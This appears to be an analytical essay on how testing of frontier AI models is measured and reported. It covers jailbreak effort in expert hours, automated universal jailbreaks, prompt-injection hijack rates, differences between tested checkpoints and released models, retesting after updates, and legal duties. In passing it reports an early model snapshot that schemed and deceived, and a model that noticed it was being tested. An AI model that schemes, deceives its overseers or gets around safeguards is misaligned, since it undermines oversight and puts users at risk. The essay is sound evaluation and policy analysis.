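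To fit such a model, testers need to record how many hours of work preceded each discovery. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports only that UK AISI's jailbreaks often took hours. Testers also need a rule for which discoveries count as new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time and separately scores how much each differs from known attacks. Reports of human red-teaming could use the same two measures.

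### Hours of expert effort

UK AISI mostly uses a simpler measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the best-known result, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

The kind of attack changed too. A publicly known method broke the first model, succeeding on 98% of requests. To break the second, the experts had to invent a complex new attack, which succeeded on 89%. This makes the improvement more convincing than the hours alone would, because an attacker could no longer just copy a method from the internet. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

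The factor of 40 is still very uncertain, because it compares only two searches, and luck strongly affects how long each one takes. If a search has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute, a 40-fold difference between two single searches is compatible with a true difference in average times of anything from almost none to more than a thousandfold. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the kind of attack needed also changed, but the factor is not a precise measure of progress.

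It also doesn't describe AI safeguards in general. The AI Security Institute found that, for the same kind of request, one recent model took about 30 minutes to break and another, from a different company, took many times longer. Models whose weights anyone can download took about 20 minutes, and their developers can't patch them after release. More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

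Later results don't extend the comparison because they mostly concern cyber misuse. In 2026, UK AISI took between hours and about two days to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. In late 2025, it took about ten minutes to get past one well-defended model's safeguards for non-biological requests. The longer times may mean that companies had extended strong protection to cyber misuse, but the models, requests and testers' skills had also changed.

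Davies himself called time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and said his team was working on better ones. The measured time depends on luck, who the testers are, what access they have, what success rate counts as a jailbreak, and when timing starts. An expert who spends three months developing a general technique and then breaks a new model in an hour can report either one hour or three months.

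Automation makes it harder to judge a patch by how many hours an expert needs to break the safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, the expert may need far fewer hours even though the safeguards are as strong as before. Testers would then have to report the number of requests and the computing cost as well as the expert's hours.

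Computing time is also an imperfect measure of how much testing a model received. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 for one portion of its work on Astra. Astra did not necessarily receive less than a third of the testing, because its figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient.

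A better measure is how often attackers succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would hijack a model through instructions hidden in outside content. The figure was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Because the number of attempts is the same for both models, the comparison doesn't depend on how long the testers kept trying.

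Testers could use human attackers in the same way. Suppose five new teams each get up to 40 hours to break a patched system. One succeeds after six hours, another after 15, and the other three fail. Together they spent 6 + 15 + 3 × 40 = 141 hours and found two jailbreaks, or about one per 70 hours. This figure includes the failed searches, whereas reporting only the fastest time would give six hours. The estimate is rough because there were only two successes, and five skilled teams are expensive. But if another five teams attacked the old version under the same conditions, testers could compare the results to see how much harder the patch had made an attack.

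## Applying the results to the released model

Even a well-run test often ends before the developer has finished changing the model. Anyone using the result then has to decide whether it also holds for the released version. Since 2024, developers' own safety reports have documented several cases in which testers had a different version.

### When the tested and released versions differed

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), outside red-teamers had attacked a "near-final checkpoint", which OpenAI also used for its own tests of dangerous capabilities. It ran its other safety tests, such as those for prohibited content, on the version it released. Between the checkpoint and the release, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions better and to put its answers in the right format. It judged that the checkpoint's results still applied because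 these improvements were incremental and the base model was the same.

This argument is weak for tests in which the model works as an agent. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi cites METR's estimate that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. A model that follows formats better should fail less often in this way. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If further training removes half of the spurious failures, the score rises to 61%, even if the model reasons no better.

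An OpenAI employee quoted in the same post confirmed that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well than the released model. He added that these tests were meant to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to showcase their abilities. thezvi replied that testing a weaker version gives a lower bound on what the released model can do, whereas a safety decision requires an upper bound.

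That objection seems right to me, except that a lower bound can be enough if the model is far from dangerous. But OpenAI's policy allowed it to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower, and it had rated o1 medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the next rating up would have blocked the release.

OpenAI did more testing on the final version of o3-mini, a smaller model that followed in January 2025. Only the red teaming and two studies of persuasion with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations based on them "remain valid" for the release. Studies with human participants are slow to repeat, so it was sensible to accept results from a near-final checkpoint for them.

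In February 2025, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. OpenAI warned that performance figures for the model in use "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. It didn't estimate by how much, so readers couldn't tell whether to allow for one percentage point or ten.

The tested version of Claude Opus 4 behaved worse than the one released in May 2025, at least according to Anthropic. Apollo Research found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported the advice in the week of the launch. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

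Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, a flaw Anthropic had not yet fixed. Nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the final model, but Anthropic had rerun similar tests and was confident from those that the final model would behave in Apollo's tests roughly as other released frontier models did.

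The reruns are reasonable evidence that Anthropic had fixed the worst problem. But one glaring fault can hide subtler ones, because it takes up testers' time and affects many of their results. A second round by Apollo could have checked the fix and looked for faults that the original problem might have hidden.

Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without new experiments. Developing those would have taken significant time, according to the passage of Anthropic's report that miclchen quotes, so Apollo gave no formal assessment that could be applied to the released model. Anthropic was right to report that there was no assessment, since readers might otherwise have assumed that Apollo had found nothing wrong.

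In April 2026, SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that, according to OpenAI, "differ slightly" from the deployed model. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed model and to report any differences "as needed". It doesn't appear to have published a separate report of a rerun. That could mean it found no important difference, or that it never reran the tests.

SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* suggests that the organization tested GPT-5.5 again. Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 biology questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. This was about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, which would therefore have scored roughly 59%. In April, the later of the two checkpoints had scored 53.2%, according to SecureBio.

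A gap of about six points is unlikely to be due to chance, because SecureBio ran the questions at least ten times and gave a margin of only 0.6 points. Refusals could explain up to half of the gap. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving those answers out would raise its score to at most 55.9%. The rest could come from differences between the checkpoint and the release, or from changes in SecureBio's settings or scoring, and SecureBio could clarify which.

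### What "representative" means

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 uses several labels for what outsiders tested. CAISI and UK AISI tested a "representative launch checkpoint", Apollo tested a "representative checkpoint of the final model", and SecureBio tested "pre-release checkpoints". OpenAI doesn't define any of these terms. According to Digital Today, UK AISI published its own report on 30 April, a week after the launch. That report apparently described what UK AISI had tested as an early checkpoint.

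Calling the tested version "representative" of the released model could mean that the weights are identical and only the name or surrounding software differs, that the developer made only small changes afterwards, or that the two versions score about the same on the developer's own tests. Capability results carry over almost automatically only in the first case, and only if the tools and token limits also match.

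Testers may have no way to check a developer's claim that a checkpoint represents the model to be released. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio explains that it had several checkpoints and presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The words "was stated" show that SecureBio was relying on OpenAI's description. SecureBio says its general policy is to test snapshots as close to the deployed configuration as possible and to disclose which ones it had.

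A checkpoint can also be representative for one test and not for another. o1's near-final checkpoint probably knew about as much biology as the release, but was worse at following the formats that agents need. Developers could replace the label with four facts:

- whether the released weights are identical to the tested ones, which a published hash can help confirm
- what kind of training took place in between, and roughly how much
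- which safeguards, tools and standing instructions differ
- how both versions scored on the same tests, with the number of attempts.

The second item may reveal something about a developer's methods. But OpenAI disclosed about as much for o1 when it said the improvements were in instruction following and formatting. Without that disclosure, readers couldn't judge which results were doubtful.

### Testing the final model or leaving a margin

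To deal with the gap, developers can either wait and test the model they are about to release, or test an earlier version and require it to be well short of the danger threshold, so that later improvements are unlikely to take the released model past it. In 2024, OpenAI's safety policy relied mainly on the first approach, while Google DeepMind said it used the second.

UK AISI considered a version of the second approach before February 2025. It would have done most of its testing on "proxy" models, which developers could supply earlier and which would be "sufficiently similar" to the final model. It called the precise definition of similarity an open scientific question.

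The margin has to cover sampling error and abilities the testers failed to bring out, as well as further training. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and an early checkpoint completes 20%. The developer might add 4 points for sampling error, 10 for missed abilities and 10 for later training. The total is 44%, so the developer can release the model without repeating the test. If the checkpoint had scored 30%, the total would be 54%, and the developer would need to test the final version or strengthen the safeguards.

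The allowances for missed abilities and later training are partly guesses. A developer can improve them using results from earlier models. If the last five models each gained 2 to 8 points between the main test and release, an allowance of 10 points is defensible, though five models are too few to rule out a larger gain.

Testing the final model avoids these guesses, at least about training. Its main drawback is that it leaves little time. The final checkpoint may not exist until a few days before launch, and a rushed test can miss abilities that a careful test of a slightly older model would have found. A bad result at that stage also puts the testers in the way of a launch the company has already planned. After the next update, the tested model is again an old version.

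The margin approach requires measurable thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds also often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, so there is no way to measure how far a model is below them.

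Even a measurable margin can be too wide. OpenAI decided in advance to investigate GPT-5.5 further if its score on a set of biochemistry tests rose by 30%. OpenAI measured the rise in percentage points, and GPT-5.4 had scored 30.97%, so GPT-5.5 would have had to score about 61%. It scored 32.32%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Setting the threshold in advance was good practice, but a model could improve enormously without reaching it.

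The amount of training left is also hard to express as a single percentage. Two models that differ only by the last 10% of their initial training on text may be nearly the same if their later training is identical. But a checkpoint that hasn't had the last third of its later training may be much worse at using tools, and so a poor guide to the final agent's performance.

Margins also become harder to use as models improve. When a model is far below every threshold, testers can run their tests months before release and accept approximate results. Once a model approaches or crosses a threshold, little or no margin is left, and the safety of the release depends on the safeguards. Safeguards don't improve steadily with training, and an update can weaken them, so a good result on an early version gives little assurance about the released model.

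The same is true of alignment. Opus 4 apparently improved after Apollo's test, but another model could get worse, and testing an early snapshot wouldn't show which way its behaviour would change.

I would therefore use both approaches for different tests. Long capability tests can use an earlier checkpoint with an explicit margin for later training, while the main alignment tests and attacks on the safeguards should include the final version. A short test of both versions can then show whether the margin was large enough.

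### Bridging tests

In a bridging test, the tester runs the same tasks on the tested and the released configurations to see whether the earlier results apply to the released one. The tester first chooses a margin, such as five percentage points, and then tries to show that the true difference between the two configurations' results is smaller than that. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

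Finding no statistically significant difference between two models is not the same as showing that they are similar. In its document on the August 2026 update, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably" to the previous ChatGPT model in most categories of prohibited content, and explained that this meant "no statistically significant difference". Such a result can be good evidence of similarity if the sample is large, but it is almost no evidence if the sample is small. If one version succeeds in three of ten attempts and another in seven of ten, the difference is not significant by the usual standard, even though it is 40 percentage points.

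An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least the margin, and the tester needs enough data to reject this in both directions. In practice, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. If the versions have the same true success rate *p*, and the margin is *m*, the number of independent runs needed on each version is about

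*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The 1.645 corresponds to 5% significance. The 1.282 corresponds to 80% power, because the 20% chance of missing a true equivalence is split between the two directions. For scores near 70% and a margin of five points, this gives 8.57 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,440 runs.

Often the tester needs to rule out a difference in only one direction, such as the release being more capable of cyberattacks than the checkpoint. This takes somewhat fewer runs, because 0.842 replaces 1.282 in the formula.

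| Margin | Runs on each version to rule out a difference either way | Runs to rule out an increase only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,440 | 1,040 |
| 10 points | 360 | 260 |
| 20 points | 90 | 65 |

Suppose a tester makes 1,440 runs on each version and gets 70% for the checkpoint and 69% for the release. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 points, so the tester can report that the versions are equivalent to within five points. If the release had scored 67%, the interval would extend to almost six points. The tester could then report neither a significant difference nor equivalence, and would have to collect more data or accept a wider margin.

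Long cyber tests can't include nearly this many attempts. UK AISI typically reports ten attempts at a simulated network attack. By the same formula, which is only approximate for so few runs, ten attempts on each version could reliably show only that their success rates are within about 60 percentage points of each other. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on these simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, 1,440 attempts on each version could use 144 billion tokens per version, which would cost $144,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

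Testers can instead compare the checkpoint and the release on shorter tasks. If the two perform alike on several hundred short hacking tasks, that is some reason to think they would perform alike on a long attack. The tasks need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on UK AISI's easier cyber tasks, so those tasks couldn't have shown any improvement in a later version. Short tasks also may not reveal a gain in persistence, which matters most in attacks with dozens of steps.

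Repeating a fixed set of questions takes less work than the table suggests if the tester only wants to know whether the scores on those questions have changed. Some questions are always easy for a model and others always hard, so the total varies less between repetitions than it would if every run used new questions. SecureBio's margin of 0.6 points on World-Class Bio is an example. If that figure is a standard error, and a rerun on the released model had the same one, ten repetitions on each version would usually be enough to show equivalence to within about 2.5 points. This would probably take a few days, and the report could then give a number instead of saying that the versions "differ slightly".

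Public access to a released model doesn't always make it easy to compare with the version tested before launch. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, but ordinary customers have them on. For a fair rerun, SecureBio would need OpenAI to switch them off again, so a developer's access agreement should cover the days after launch as well as the days before.

Differences between checkpoints can also add up across bridging tests. If checkpoint B is within five points of checkpoint A, and the release is within five points of B, the release could still be almost ten points from A. Two studies may also use different tasks or conditions, the kind of mismatch Reynolds warns about. For example, a bridging test on multiple-choice questions provides little evidence about an agent with tools, even if both studies were sound.

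### Changes after release

If a developer keeps updating its model after release, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. UK AISI lists changes after release that could warrant new tests, including new tools, training for a specific field, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and letting customers fine-tune the model. It also lists developments outside the company, such as new software for running agents or a new way to get past the safeguards. These can make an old result misleading even if the developer hasn't changed anything.

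Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. A workable minimum might be:

| Change | Minimum retest |
| --- | --- |
| New weights under the same name | Bridging test, known attacks and the main alignment tests |
| New tool or higher token limit | Tasks and attacks that use it |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Attempts to train the refusals away |
| Looser classifier or wider trusted access | Known attacks and some fresh ones |
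| New agent software or jailbreak from outside | Capability tests with the software, or the jailbreak itself |

UK AISI's system of tiers could reduce the work of retesting. Its lightest tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results lead to expert red teaming and, if necessary, studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. A developer could run the lightest tier after each substantial update and bring outside testers back when a score passes a threshold they had agreed on beforehand.

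Each new version should be compared with the last version that testers examined fully, not just with the previous update. Suppose a model becomes two points worse at refusing dangerous requests in each of six updates. Each update stays within a five-point limit, but the total decline is 12 points. OpenAI generally takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models. That suits a customer choosing between current products, but it can hide gradual drift because the reference point moves too.

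Developers can also check whether pre-release predictions match what happens in use. When OpenAI compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's real conversations, the rates of prohibited content typically differed by a factor of 1.2. A real rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear in the simulation as 12, or as about 8. GPT-5.5 was already in use, so the comparison tested the simulation's accuracy, but the same method could show whether a pre-release forecast was accurate. OpenAI couldn't check its April forecasts this way, but it promised to make such checks a priority for future models.

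### Legal duties after a change

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers these questions in more detail than American law does. It calls for signatories to set safety margins that allow for, among other things, capability improvements after an assessment. It also lets a signatory skip external evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already had the full assessment.

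The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. The Code gives no figure for "negligible". A developer that ran each benchmark only a few times could mistake a large margin of error for similarity, so the AI Office, which oversees the Code, should ask how many times each benchmark was run.

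Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model and update it when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, serious incidents and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the reason is a deliberate change that signatories are making to a model already on the market, they must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

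This is close to the retesting rule that external testers would want, but its effect depends on what the developer considers material. An update that makes a model slightly more willing to answer biology questions might not count, and five such updates might not either if the developer assesses each one separately.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The framework also covers models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what would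 count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their reports and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require those evaluators to have tested the released version. A developer could comply by reporting that outside evaluators had tested an earlier checkpoint, or that none had tested the model.
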